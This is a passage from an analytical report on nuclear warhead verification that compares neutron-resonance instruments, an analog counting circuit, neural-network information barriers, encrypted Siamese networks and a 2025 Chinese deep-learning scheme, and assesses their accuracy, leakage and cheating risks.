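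An accelerator with a 15-metre flight path is also hard to bring to a weapons plant. *Feasibility study of a compact Neutron Resonance Transmission Analysis instrument* (2019) simulated a version with a small neutron generator, and Zalavadia and colleagues built one with a 2-metre path at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab. Within two hours, it could show the resonances of highly enriched uranium, depleted uranium and reactor-grade plutonium. The researchers worked out the uranium's enrichment to within 5% of the known value and the plutonium's composition to within 6%. The system recorded all of this data digitally, and a host would not want an inspector to have it unencrypted.

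### A counter with 500 parts

In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (May 2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues replaced the digital recorder with a circuit of about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, which are large enough to inspect one by one.

After each neutron pulse, a capacitor charges at a steady rate, so its voltage measures the time since the pulse. The circuit starts accepting signals at one voltage and stops at another. Outside that window, an amplifier sends the detector's signal to ground. The next stage rejects signals that are too weak or too strong to be neutrons, and a row of lights shows the count in binary. The operator times the run with a stopwatch. Only the amplifier's 15 components handle the detector's raw signal.

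The researchers counted neutrons in one energy window around a uranium-235 resonance at 8.8 electronvolts and in another where uranium has no resonance. The ratio of the first count rate to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. They included the second window to catch a host that substitutes a material absorbing neutrons at all energies.

The experiment used a foil of 91.7% enriched uranium as the genuine item, a depleted uranium plate as the hoax, and strips of 19.8% enriched uranium as the secret filter. The ratio was 0.372 for the genuine item and 0.482 for the hoax, a difference of six standard deviations. Counting took about three hours for the genuine item and 74 minutes for the hoax.

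Those figures leave out a day when the neutron generator was unstable. After the researchers used a digital recorder to help correct that day's results, the two ratios were 0.382 and 0.465, only about 3.6 standard deviations apart. Counting in both windows at once should solve this, because a drifting source would affect both counts equally. The hoax was also about as easy to detect as a uranium swap can be, and Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or changes of shape.

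### Why the designers avoided digital parts

The early experiments used digital electronics to record the spectra, although Danagoulian told Murphy in 2016 that "you can't hack the laws of nature". Physical encryption protects the host if the electronics leak data, but it doesn't protect the inspector if someone has rigged them to report a match.

Kowitt and colleagues argue that nobody can fully inspect a modern chip, because it may have millions of transistors with features around 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Philippe and d'Errico (2020) likewise warn in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* that people can alter hardware below the level of a single transistor. By contrast, an inspector can X-ray, test or cut open a resistor and compare it with the parts list. Old computers like those Kütt and Glaser proposed are easier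 to inspect, but inspectors would still have to check their software.

The case for analog parts is convincing for the circuit, but the circuit is only part of the apparatus. Someone could still substitute a doctored component at the factory or in transit, and Kowitt and colleagues do not address how to authenticate the detector, its power supply, the cables or the neutron generator. The circuit is also less flexible, since changing what it measures means adjusting or rebuilding hardware.

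Adding a neural network would give up most of what the designers gained. Even a small network that combines a spectrum of 1,000 counts into 50 sums needs about 50,000 weights. With one resistor per weight, that is 100 times as many parts as the whole circuit has, so in practice the designers would have to go back to a digital chip. The network would also need the full spectrum, which the circuit is designed to discard. It could use the two counts alone, but comparing their ratio with an agreed threshold already does the same job, and either side can check the result with a pocket calculator.

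A network might be more useful away from the equipment. Inspectors could run one at home on the encrypted spectra from the earlier methods to look for subtle differences between template and candidate, but the host would worry that the same software could help inspectors estimate what the foil was hiding. It would be safer to use software before the treaty is signed, to search simulated hoaxes for any that give the right counts in both windows. Physicists on both sides could check each one it found, and negotiators could then move a window or add another.

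## Neural networks as information barriers: two designs from 2023

The MIT researchers kept digital parts out of their latest circuit, but in 2023 two other teams made a neural network part of the information barrier. Sandia's design condenses the gamma spectrum into a smaller set of numbers before anything can store it. Two physicists in Romania designed a system that records everything, encrypts it, and runs the network on the encrypted data. Both designs are early work, and their developers tested them only on simulated radiation.

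### Sandia's buffered classifier

A germanium detector registers each gamma ray as an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. Ordinary software sorts the pulses into energy channels and counts them to produce a spectrum. *Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification* (Komkov, Hecht and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that skips this counting. It uses one neural network to add each pulse to a set of running sums, called the buffer, and then discards the pulse. After an agreed number of pulses, a second network uses the sums to label the material as weapons-grade or not, and the inspector learns only that label.

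The formula for each sum is:

*a*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ + *b*

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of pulses in channel *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that each of those pulses adds to sum *j*, and *b* is a constant. Adding the weights pulse by pulse gives the same total as applying them to a finished spectrum. The developers can therefore train the network on complete simulated spectra, and the inspection device never has to assemble a spectrum.

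An invented example with four channels, two sums and 100 pulses shows what the buffer hides:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pulse adds to the first sum | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Each pulse adds to the second sum | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| True number of pulses | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Number rebuilt from the two sums | 27 | 23 | 31 | 19 |

With *b* set to zero, the first sum is 70 and the second is 30. Many different spectra would give the same two totals. The bottom row shows the one with the smallest sum of squares, calculated with a standard formula called the pseudo-inverse. Its tallest peak is in channel 3, while the original spectrum's tallest peak is in channel 1.

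Komkov and colleagues trained the network both to make fewer classification errors and to make the original spectra harder to reconstruct. For the second aim, the training software rebuilt each spectrum from its sums with the pseudo-inverse, measured how far the result was from the original, and adjusted the weights to increase the difference. Training only for accuracy might have produced weights that preserved a recognisable spectrum. The two aims can conflict, because the peaks that distinguish weapons-grade plutonium from reactor-grade are among the details the host wants to hide.

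The method also rules out some useful processing. In a gamma spectrum, most channels have very few counts and a few have a great many, so programmers would normally take logarithms, or something similar, to even them out. But the logarithm of a total can't be found by adding up logarithms, so the software would need the finished count in each channel, which is the spectrum it is supposed to avoid. Only the second network, which runs after the last pulse, can use anything more complicated than multiplication and addition.

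### What 86% accuracy would mean

The researchers used 72,857 simulated spectra for training, setting aside a tenth of them to monitor progress, and another 8,096 for the final test. Each spectrum had 8,127 channels. About 40% represented weapons-grade material inside random layers of shielding. The researchers defined weapons-grade as plutonium with 94% plutonium-239 or uranium with at least 90% uranium-235. The rest represented medical, industrial and natural sources, along with uranium and plutonium below those thresholds. The method for generating these objects was public and used no warhead designs, so a host and an inspector could share both the data and the trained network.

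The best version reached 86% accuracy, averaged over the two classes with equal weight. A network without the buffer reached 89%, so the buffer accounts for only three of the 14 percentage points of error.

Suppose an inspector checks 90 genuine warheads and ten hoaxes without weapons-grade material, and the classifier gets 14% of each wrong. It would reject about 13 genuine warheads and pass one or two hoaxes. More than half of the roughly 21 rejected items would be genuine, so no government could credibly accuse another of cheating on the basis of these rejections.

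In practice the errors would probably not be spread so evenly. If all the genuine warheads were of one type, their spectra would be nearly the same, and the classifier might accept or reject almost all of them. The 86% is the share of a very mixed collection of objects that the classifier labelled correctly, and it does not measure how reliable the classifier would be on any one of them.

Repeating the measurement would not fix these errors, because the simulated spectra had no counting noise. Real measurements would add random errors as well. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), a study of how to verify limits on very small nuclear tests, accounts for counting noise by making ten noisy variants of each selected spectrum. It keeps all ten in the same subset when dividing the data, so the test set never contains near-copies of training examples.

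Some of Sandia's errors came from where the researchers set the cutoff. *List Mode Inference Using Linear Classifiers for Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Padilla, Komkov and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler version that drops the second network and keeps only four running scores, for uranium, plutonium, a combination of the two, and everything else. The label is whichever class has the highest score. This version distinguished weapons-grade material from other sources 83% of the time and picked the right class 73% of the time.

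The network's most common mistake was to label other material as weapons-grade uranium. The simulated enrichments ranged from 20% to 92%, so many of the "other" examples were uranium just below the 90% line, which gives off almost the same gamma rays as uranium just above it. Most of these gamma rays have energies below 200 keV, so a little shielding makes the uranium hard to identify. A treaty could avoid the first problem by leaving a gap between the enrichment levels that pass and those that fail.

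*Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, the project's final report by Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, gives an accuracy of over 90%. But this is an attribute check, so even a perfect score would show only that the item contained weapons-grade material.

### Rebuilding the spectrum from the sums

Komkov and colleagues call the buffer irreversible. To test this, they showed human analysts a large selection of spectra rebuilt from the sums, and the analysts could not identify any of them. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because all the spectra were rebuilt with the pseudo-inverse, the one method that the training was designed to counter.

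The pseudo-inverse also ignores everything an inspector knows about radiation. In the four-channel example, suppose the inspector knows that plutonium pulses fall in the first three channels in the proportions 3:2:1, while background pulses are spread evenly over all four. Call the number of plutonium pulses *P* and the number of background pulses *B*. The two sums then give:

(5/6)*P* + (1/2)*B* = 70

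(1/6)*P* + (1/2)*B* = 30

The only solution is *P* = 60 and *B* = 40, which exactly reproduces the spectrum the pseudo-inverse got wrong (40, 30, 20 and 10).

A real spectrum has thousands of channels, but perhaps 20 numbers, such as the isotopic mix and the thickness of each layer, could describe the object that produced it. If so, even 64 sums would supply more equations than unknowns. An inspector could simulate thousands of plausible warheads and keep the ones whose sums matched, much as scientists at Livermore reportedly did with the full Black Sea spectrum. Or the inspector could train a neural network on simulated designs to estimate the spectrum directly from the sums. Either attack might fail, since different designs might give similar sums, but Sandia's test with the analysts did not cover these attacks.

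Work on a related problem shows how much prior knowledge can help. Fichtlscherer and colleagues simulated 1,030 X-ray readings of a layered sphere, each a single number with 1% noise, and used them to reconstruct the density in a cube of 8,000 cells. That would normally be far too few readings, but they assumed that cells at the same distance from a known centre had the same density, and they favoured solutions with sharp boundaries between layers. This let them reconstruct spheres with two and three layers, though with some inaccuracy. The result does not break Sandia's design, because the readings were not sums of gamma pulses, but an attacker could use the same strategy.

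A small but revealing peak might also survive, because the training increased the average squared error, which depends mostly on the tallest peaks. The paper reports that analysts could not read reconstructions from buffers of up to 512 sums, but the most accurate network used 1,024. Anyone who could read the sums after every pulse would not need to solve equations. In the example, a pulse that adds 2 to the first sum and subtracts 1 from the second must belong to channel 3.

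Normally the inspector would see only the label, not the sums. If something went wrong, such as a leak or the device falling into the wrong hands, the buffer should reveal less than a stored spectrum would, though nobody has shown how much less. A proof would have to show a limit on how much the sums could change an inspector's beliefs about the warhead. In the ideal case, P(design | sums) = P(design), meaning that reading the sums would not change how likely the inspector considers each possible design. Komkov and colleagues promised a rigorous proof of irreversibility in a later publication, but none seems to have appeared by late 2026.

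### Comparing two warheads under encryption

The Romanian design is a template check that uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, like MIT's 2018 experiment. A beam scans the item at 900 points, and eight detectors each record a 750-channel spectrum at each point, so one scan contains 5.4 million numbers. The design lacks the secret foil used in MIT's version, so the raw data amount to a picture of the warhead.

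The physicists used a Siamese network to compare the scans. It has two branches with the same weights. One branch reduces the template's scan to 720 numbers, and the other does the same for the candidate's. A final step compares the two lists and produces a similarity score between 0 and 1. Because the network learns how to compare items rather than what a particular warhead looks like, its developers can train it on random objects and then use it on a warhead type it has never processed.

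For training and testing, the developers simulated 100 random arrangements of heavy metals and a light material standing in for explosive, and made eight pairs from each. Pairs that differed only in position, in the energy spread of the beam, or by an isotopic change of less than 10% counted as matches. Pairs with a different shape, different resonances or a larger isotopic change counted as hoaxes. This trained the network to accept small isotopic changes, so a host could try to keep a change just under the 10% limit.

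The network was then validated on variations of a published Black Sea warhead model. Some replaced the weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium or uranium, while others had thinner explosive, or cylinders or plates instead of spheres. Without encryption, the network was right 93.8% of the time, which corresponds to 30 of the 32 pairs. The test was small, and all the pairs came from one warhead model.

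To protect the scans, the physicists used homomorphic encryption, which lets one party calculate with another party's numbers without being able to read them. In a toy version, a host hides the number 5 by adding 1,000 and the number 7 by adding 2,000. A helper adds 1,005 to 2,007 and returns 3,012. The host subtracts 3,000 and gets 12, and the helper never learns the 5 or the 7. Real schemes hide numbers much more securely and can evaluate a whole neural network. They also add a little random error to every encrypted number. The error grows with each calculation, so the software has to reduce it regularly or nobody can decrypt the answer.

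Three parties take part in the procedure. The host owns the warhead and the measuring equipment. The inspector brings the template, a warhead that other methods have already confirmed as genuine. An independent overseeing authority owns the network and runs it on the encrypted scans. The host and the inspector may each submit a limited number of test measurements first to check that the system works.

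### What the 7-bit limit cost

The full network was too big to run under encryption in 2023. The physicists used Concrete, a software library from the company Zama. At the time, Concrete could handle numbers of at most 7 bits, or 128 values. According to Zama's *Compute with Quantized Functions*, the limit in its machine-learning tools applied to a network's inputs, its weights and the running totals inside it. The totals are the hardest to keep small. If the inputs range from 0 to 31 and every weight is 1 or −1, four inputs of 31 can already add up to 124.

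So the physicists ran a much smaller network on data from one scan point and one detector, which reduced the input from 5.4 million numbers to 750. This version can only compare what lies in the beam's path at that point, so it cannot check an item's shape.

Without encryption, the small network labelled all 34 validation samples correctly. The full network scored 93.8%, but on a different and harder task, and the small network managed only about 90% on the more varied training and test objects. With encryption, its accuracy fell to 93.4% over 16 runs through the same 34 samples. The physicists also report that it accepted 77.5% of the genuine items (its recall), and it never accepted a hoax.

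These percentages fit a set of ten genuine samples and 24 hoaxes. Over 16 runs, the network would have rejected 36 of 160 genuine samples and all 384 hoaxes. The overall accuracy looks high mainly because most of the samples were hoaxes, so a network that rejected everything would have scored 71%. In a programme with 100 genuine warheads, a recall of 77.5% would mean 22 or 23 false alarms.

The physicists argue that a false alarm would lead to a more thorough search. That is reasonable for one or two warheads, but with more than 20 the host would have to accept many extra measurements, and the inspector might start to treat rejections as routine. Repeating the encrypted calculation could help, because the same network made no mistakes on these samples without encryption. If each run failed independently, only about 1% of genuine items would fail three times in a row. But if a few borderline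 samples caused most of the rejections, those samples would tend to fail again.

The encrypted validation was also slow, taking about 350 hours on a single processor thread. That is about ten hours per comparison if the figure covers one pass through the samples, or 39 minutes if it covers all 16 passes.

Newer tools have largely removed the 7-bit limit. Zama's *How can I change the 7-bit precision limit, it is too small?* records an increase to 8 bits, and Zama's *Accumulator bit-width* says that the software now supports 16 by splitting large numbers into smaller blocks and recombining them. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 values, compared with 128 for 7 bits. Higher precision still slows computation, so developers typically round the totals to 6 bits, according to a reply in the forum thread *How do Concrete-ML / FINN get the accumulator bit-width*. *A Scalable Architecture for Efficient Multi-bit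 Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) still describes narrow numbers as a constraint on this type of encryption, and presents a specialised processor that works with up to 10 bits.

The loss of accuracy under encryption also looks avoidable. *Deep Neural Networks for Encrypted Inference with TFHE* describes a method that uses the same type of encryption and gives identical results with and without it. If this method works for the small warhead network, the 36 false alarms should disappear.

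Speed has improved even more, at least with a different type of encryption that works with approximate numbers. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran BERT-Base, an older language model, on encrypted text in about 5 to 13 seconds using eight graphics processors. Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, took about 22 to 41 seconds to process an encrypted 128-token prompt on similar machines. Both models are much larger than the 2023 warhead network.

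The full Siamese network could probably run under encryption today, and computing power no longer looks like the main obstacle. Someone would still have to adapt the network to the newer software and test it, and each comparison of two full scans would require encrypting 10.8 million numbers.

### What each side still has to trust

The two designs protect different secrets from different people:

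| | Sandia's buffered classifier | Siamese network under encryption |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Whether the item contains weapons-grade material | Whether the item matches the template |
| Secret it protects | The gamma spectrum | The scans of both warheads |
| Protected from | Anyone who later reads the device's memory | The authority that runs the network |
| What the host must trust | The device really discards each pulse, and nobody can rebuild the spectrum from the sums | Nobody else can decrypt the scans |
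| What the inspector must trust | The device uses the agreed weights on real pulses | The template is genuine, the host submits real scans, and the decrypted score is true |

Encryption gives the stronger protection against whoever runs the network, because it does not depend on how well that party can guess spectra. But someone has to decrypt the score, and the physicists leave the handling of keys to later work. An inspector who holds the key can read any encrypted scans they obtain, while a host who holds it can misreport the score. The two could split the key so that decryption needs both of them, and agree to decrypt only the score, but they would still need a way to enforce that agreement.

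The host could also cheat before the encryption starts. It owns the measuring equipment, so it could scan the template, add some random variation, and submit the result as the candidate's scan. The network would correctly report that the two scans match, even if the real candidate were a block of lead. The physicists assume that nobody has tampered with any step between the measurement and the analysis, but an inspector would need to establish that.

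Inspectors might try to catch this by shuffling covered containers and including an object they know does not match, which would expose a host that always submitted the template's data. But the equipment handles each scan before encrypting it, so rigged software could recognise the host's own hoax and substitute the template's data only for that scan.

Sandia's classifier has a similar weakness. A rigged device could ignore the pulses and show a pass, or secretly compile them into an ordinary spectrum. The software cannot show that it discards the pulses, so both sides would have to examine the processor. MIT's analog circuit also keeps only running totals, but it does so with about 500 simple parts, whereas the front end of Sandia's most accurate network has more than eight million weights.

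The developers also disagree about who should have the network. Sandia's team wants a transparent algorithm that both sides can study. The Romanian physicists would limit access to theirs, because a host with a full copy could use its genuine warhead to work out which altered spectra would still pass. They think a host could not build an object to match most of these spectra, but a host that controls the equipment can submit a false spectrum without building anything. Even with untampered equipment, a passive gamma check like Sandia's might pass a fake warhead if a host can imitate a real one's gamma signature, a possibility that Fichtlscherer and Kütt investigated.

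Since 2023, Sandia's researchers have worked on some of these gaps. In *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control*, Negus, Goss and colleagues (2024) built a simple prototype that measures a mock warhead and records only encrypted outputs, which inspectors can evaluate later at a place of their choice. They say inspectors could use existing tools to gain confidence in how the system collects and encrypts the data. Evaluating the outputs elsewhere is more convenient than doing everything at the host's site, but the host would have to be confident that nobody could break the encryption for as long as the warhead design must stay secret, which could be decades.

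*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes supplying a barrier's hardware separately from its firmware, the built-in software. Presumably this would make it harder for one party to rig both. In another Sandia project, *Object Detection of Components in a Radiograph for Treaty Verification*, Marshall, Komkov and Brubaker (2023) use deep learning to check X-ray images for particular components, so that no inspector has to look at the image. Such a network would need the whole image, and the host would again have to be sure that the device did not keep it.

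## The Chinese deep-learning warhead check of 2025

The Romanian network and the Princeton protocol both need a genuine warhead as a reference. In April 2025 a team at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, part of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation, published a method intended to work without one. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu et al., 2025) keeps the bubble detectors from Princeton's design and replaces the reference warhead with a neural network trained on simulations.

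The Chinese researchers objected to templates, which compare a warhead with a reference, because the inspector can't be sure the reference is a real warhead, the reference may leak design secrets during inspections, and it can only confirm warheads of its own type. They also distrusted ordinary information barriers, because complex electronics can hide a back door.

Lyu and colleagues built on a 2017 proposal by Yan Jie, a physicist at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. Yan suggested scrambling the neutrons from a warhead with a plastic wall and comparing the result with a template. Lyu's team kept the wall. Each arrangement of the wall gives different readings for the same warhead, and there are far too many arrangements to list, so the team simulated a sample of them and trained a network to find the boundary between readings a genuine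 warhead could produce and readings it could not.

### How an inspection would work

A small americium-lithium source sends neutrons into the item. The team wanted neutrons below 1 MeV because these readily split uranium-235 but rarely split uranium-238. The splitting nuclei release faster neutrons, some of which pass through a polyethylene plate 10 centimetres thick. The plate has 400 holes in a square grid, and the host fills 60% of them with polyethylene rods in a secret pattern. The rods deflect neutrons, so the bubble detectors behind the plate record a jumbled map instead of the warhead's round outline. The simulated array has 1,024 detectors, although another passage in the paper describes 256.

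The inspection would then run as follows:

1. The host declares data about its nuclear material.
2. The inspector builds computer models from the declaration while the host supervises. The two sides run the simulations together, train the network and seal the finished program.
3. They prepare numbered rods and detectors, and spot-check that the numbers match those in the program.
4. The inspector picks a number. The host fills the plate to its own random design and sets up the detectors in order.
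5. The inspector starts the neutron source, then enters the detector counts into the program, which answers 1 for genuine or 0 for fake.

The paper is unclear about who knows the pattern. It describes a database of patterns that both sides set up, but also says that the inspector does not know how the host arranged the rods. If the inspector could work out which of those patterns the host had used, the plate would hide much less.

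The detectors could also count neutrons from the source itself. The simulation ignores neutrons below 0.5 MeV to prevent this, but any source neutrons between 0.5 and 1 MeV could still be counted. Princeton's simulated 0.3 MeV beam avoided this overlap. An experiment would have to show how many of the counts come from fission.

### What the team simulated

The main warhead model was a simplified public design that Steve Fetter and colleagues published in 1990. It has a hollow core of weapons-grade uranium inside layers of metal and explosive. The team also used other warhead designs, which it said it could not publish.

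| Simulated item | Answer it should get | What the example readings looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead with a weapons-grade core | Genuine | The standard for comparison |
| Same warhead with the core's enrichment cut to 49% | Fake | Clearly fewer neutrons |
| Same warhead with 4 kilograms of uranium removed | Fake | Clearly fewer neutrons |
| Loose pieces with the mass and enrichment of the genuine core | Genuine | Close to the genuine warhead |
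| Loose pieces with the mass and enrichment of the 49% core | Fake | Close to the 49% fake |

Everything was simulated, including the neutron source and the detectors. Lyu and colleagues explain how to test a network on examples kept out of training, but they give no accuracy figure, so nobody can tell how often their network raises false alarms or misses hoaxes. They also do not report how many examples they used or how long a measurement would take. The published evidence is mostly a set of maps in which the genuine items look different from the fakes.

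The English abstract also mentions fakes with lead in place of the fissile material, but the paper gives no readings for them. As evidence of accuracy, the abstract says that the network identified various items with enough material to sustain a chain reaction as true warheads, but a network that always answered "genuine" would do the same.

Cutting the enrichment to 49% is also a large change. In an earlier Chinese paper, *Study on Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technology*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a harder test for a simpler algorithm, which labels a new reading by finding the most similar examples in a database. As in the 2025 study, they scrambled simulated neutrons with a physical mask. They report that their system was very good at detecting uranium whose enrichment had fallen from 96% to 70% or lower, as well as slight changes of shape.

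### Loose uranium passes

Lyu and colleagues want loose pieces to pass because, they reason, a network that cannot distinguish a warhead from a pile of uranium has not learned anything about the warhead's shape. This is a fair argument about the network's output, but letting loose pieces pass makes the method much less useful for dismantlement. A host could put loose weapons-grade uranium in the container, get a pass, and keep the warhead.

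This is therefore an attribute check, like AVNG or Sandia's classifier, although its designers call it a zero-knowledge protocol. According to the paper, it tests whether the item meets the basic condition for a weapon, which is having enough uranium of the right enrichment to sustain a chain reaction. But a chain reaction also depends on the uranium's shape and what surrounds it, so the same pieces spread around a crate might not sustain one.

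To pass off 100 fakes, the host would still need 100 warheads' worth of weapons-grade uranium. This might deter a state with little to spare, but probably not Russia, which had enough to dilute 500 tonnes after the Cold War.

Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe a broad consensus that templates suit many items of one type, while attribute checks suit items of different types with similar features. They add that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat. Lyu and colleagues' method reflects this trade-off, since one network might cover every uranium warhead in an arsenal but could not reject a box of the right metal.

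Checking another attribute, such as symmetry, could help, because a heap of loose pieces would probably fail that test. Yan and Glaser report that Yan's academy completed a system in 2011 that checks six attributes of plutonium parts, including symmetry, behind an information barrier. But a uranium version would have to measure something about the item's shape, which the plastic plate is there to hide.

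A host might also put a small neutron emitter inside a fake to make up for the missing fission neutrons. Inspectors could catch this by taking a second reading without the americium-lithium source, since the emitter would still produce neutrons. The published procedure does not include this reading, but it would be easy to add.

The tolerance for loose pieces does have one practical advantage. If loose pieces give nearly the same readings as a warhead, a laboratory can test the method on ordinary blocks of enriched uranium, without using a warhead or design secrets. That would be a sensible next step.

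### Would a simple count do as well?

Lyu and colleagues say that fakes produce clearly fewer neutrons, and that plates with the same share of holes filled interfere with the signal equally, whatever the pattern. If both are true, an inspector could add up the counts from all the detectors and compare the total with a threshold.

Individual detectors in the team's example maps read from roughly 20 to 80. If the average is 50, the 1,024 detectors record a total of about 51,000 neutrons, and counting noise changes this by only about 0.4%. Moving the rods probably changes the total more, since a rod in the middle of the plate should stop more neutrons than one at the edge. If, for illustration, a new pattern typically shifts the total by 3% and a fake produces 20% fewer neutrons, or about 41,000, then a cut-off at 46,000 would keep both error rates below one in a thousand.

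A network might still do better than a plain total on fakes closer to the threshold. It could recognise from the map that many rods were in the middle, and allow for the lower total. The team could easily check this by adding up the readings it already has, but the paper makes no such comparison. If the plain total did nearly as well, it would be the better choice for a treaty, because the two sides could write the threshold into the text and would have no sealed program to argue about.

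### Repeating the test

The paper explains zero-knowledge proofs with the cave example and calculates that someone without the password has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing 16 rounds. It then says that repeated measurements with random plates verify a warhead by the same principle.

The comparison is weak. In the cave, each of Bob's choices gives a bluffer a new chance of failing. In the warhead check, a new plate changes the readings, but the fake and the network stay the same, so a fake with just enough uranium to pass behind one plate will probably pass behind the next.

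Suppose a host has 100 different fakes. The network always accepts five of them and accepts each of the others one time in ten, at random. About 14 or 15 fakes would pass one round. Five rounds would eliminate nearly all the random errors, but the same five fakes would still pass, even after 16 or 1,000 rounds.

Repetition also increases false alarms if a single failure counts against the host. With a random false alarm rate of 2% per round, about 28% of genuine warheads would fail at least once in 16 rounds. The parties could instead accept the result of the majority of rounds, but that would make it easier for borderline fakes to pass.

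The rounds also take time. The Sandia panel that reviewed Princeton's protocol (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*) thought each measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. At an hour each, 16 rounds on each of 100 warheads would take about 67 days of continuous measurement. Inspectors would learn more from a few rounds that changed what the detectors could pick up, for example by turning the item or moving the source.

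### What the readings reveal

Princeton's preloaded detectors hide how much material a warhead contains, because every genuine warhead brings them to the same agreed total. Lyu and colleagues' detectors start empty, so their total depends on how much uranium-235 the item contains.

An inspector could use that total to estimate the mass. The inspector knows the source and the share of holes filled, and has helped to run thousands of simulations, which could also be used to train a second network to estimate mass instead of giving a yes-or-no result. The team's results suggest that this would work, because loose pieces gave nearly the same readings as the warhead. If shape has little effect, the total depends mostly on mass and enrichment.

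Suppose 1% more uranium-235 raises the total by 0.7%, and the choice of pattern shifts the total at random by 3%. One reading would then give the amount of uranium-235 to within about 4%, and the average of 16 readings would give it to within about 1%. So the extra rounds meant to give the inspector more confidence would also let the inspector measure the host's secret more precisely. The inspector can't separate mass from enrichment using the total alone, but can safely guess that a weapon's uranium is more than 90% enriched.

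The warhead's shape may also leak. If the host fills 60% of the holes at random each time, every hole is full in about 60% of the rounds. Averaged over many rounds, the plate therefore blocks neutrons evenly, and the pattern that hid the warhead fades. In the team's map without a plate, detector readings range from about 60 to 116 and clearly show a ball. If a typical pattern shifts each detector by 12 counts, averaging over 100 warheads of the same type would reduce the shift to about one count, and a blurred picture of the ball would probably reappear. Lyu and colleagues show that one plate hides the outline, but they do not test what an inspector could learn from many plates.

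The host could shuffle the detectors before anyone reads them, as the Sandia panel suggested for Princeton's protocol. That would hide the shape but leave the total visible, and a network trained on maps would have no map to work with. Alternatively, the host could keep the readings secret and reveal only the network's answer. This would protect the mass, but it would amount to an electronic information barrier, which the team set out to avoid.

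One advantage of empty detectors is that inspectors could safely test the Chinese method on a known fake, such as low-enriched uranium, before each inspection. Marleau and colleagues expected that any system would have to show that it rejects false items, but in Princeton's protocol a failed match exposes part of the preload.

### Training from the host's declaration

The network learns what counts as genuine from simulations based on the host's declaration. Suppose the host declares 30% less uranium per warhead than it uses. The network would learn to accept that smaller amount, and the host could later submit fakes containing only that much. The real warheads would probably pass too, since they produce more neutrons, so the check would not expose the false declaration.

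The inspector therefore has to trust a declaration instead of a reference warhead, which is not obviously an improvement, because an inspector can at least choose a reference warhead from a missile on duty. Inspectors could run the finished program on such a warhead and check that its total is close to the total expected from the declaration. Alternatively, the treaty could set a minimum amount, like the two kilograms of plutonium that AVNG's designers chose. But Yan and Glaser found no consensus on exact thresholds even for basic attributes.

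Lyu and colleagues also do not specify how detailed the host's declaration for joint training would be. Declaring the exact mass and enrichment would disclose two of the host's secrets before the first measurement, but rough figures would make the simulations rough too. If the team's unpublished designs are too sensitive for a Chinese journal, China is unlikely to share them with a foreign inspector during training.

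The two sides could avoid this by training only on public models and loose pieces. The network would then have to work on real designs it was not trained on. The team added loose pieces and other designs to its validation set partly to test this ability, but the result is hard to judge without error rates.

### Press reports and later responses

The paper attracted attention through a story in the South China Morning Post. A reprint in Malaysia's The Star, *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, said that the researchers had generated "millions" of virtual components and achieved "extremely high accuracy". The Russian state news agency TASS repeated both claims, but the paper contains no figures to support either. The report also said that, according to the study, several rounds could reduce the odds of deception to nearly zero, but the paper gives such odds only for the cave example.

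This was not the first use of AI for warhead verification either, since the two network designs from 2023 and He and colleagues' work came earlier. The zero-knowledge protocol came from Princeton and Microsoft, though the story traced it to a joint proposal by Chinese and American scientists. The confusion probably arose because Yan was affiliated with Princeton when writing the review with Glaser.

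The project faced three hurdles, according to The Star: training and testing the AI on sensitive nuclear data, convincing Chinese military leaders that the system would not leak secrets, and persuading other countries, especially the United States, to give up older methods. The Star says only the first has been cleared. Even that seems generous, because the team has not published a test on real uranium, and outsiders cannot examine the secret designs it used.

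The second hurdle may be the hardest for this design, because the readings would probably reveal how much uranium is in a warhead.

Outside China, Kowitt and colleagues cited the paper in May 2026 as a sign of international interest in physical encryption, but they did not assess its results. Their own analog circuit keeps only two counts because they worry that detailed measurements contain too much data for anyone to easily prove that no secrets are hidden in them. The same concern applies to the 1,024 detector readings.

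The third hurdle is mainly political. China's policy paper of November 2025 repeated that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*. The Star put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and America's at 3,748. In May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* predicted that the two presidents would avoid the subject at their summit, but said they could make progress on the risk that AI might escalate a nuclear crisis.

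*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise suggests that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than other nuclear agreements. The centre has started a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. One could be a joint trial of the Chinese method on uranium outside a warhead, since neither country would have to provide a warhead.

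## Satellites, cameras and radio waves in place of inspectors

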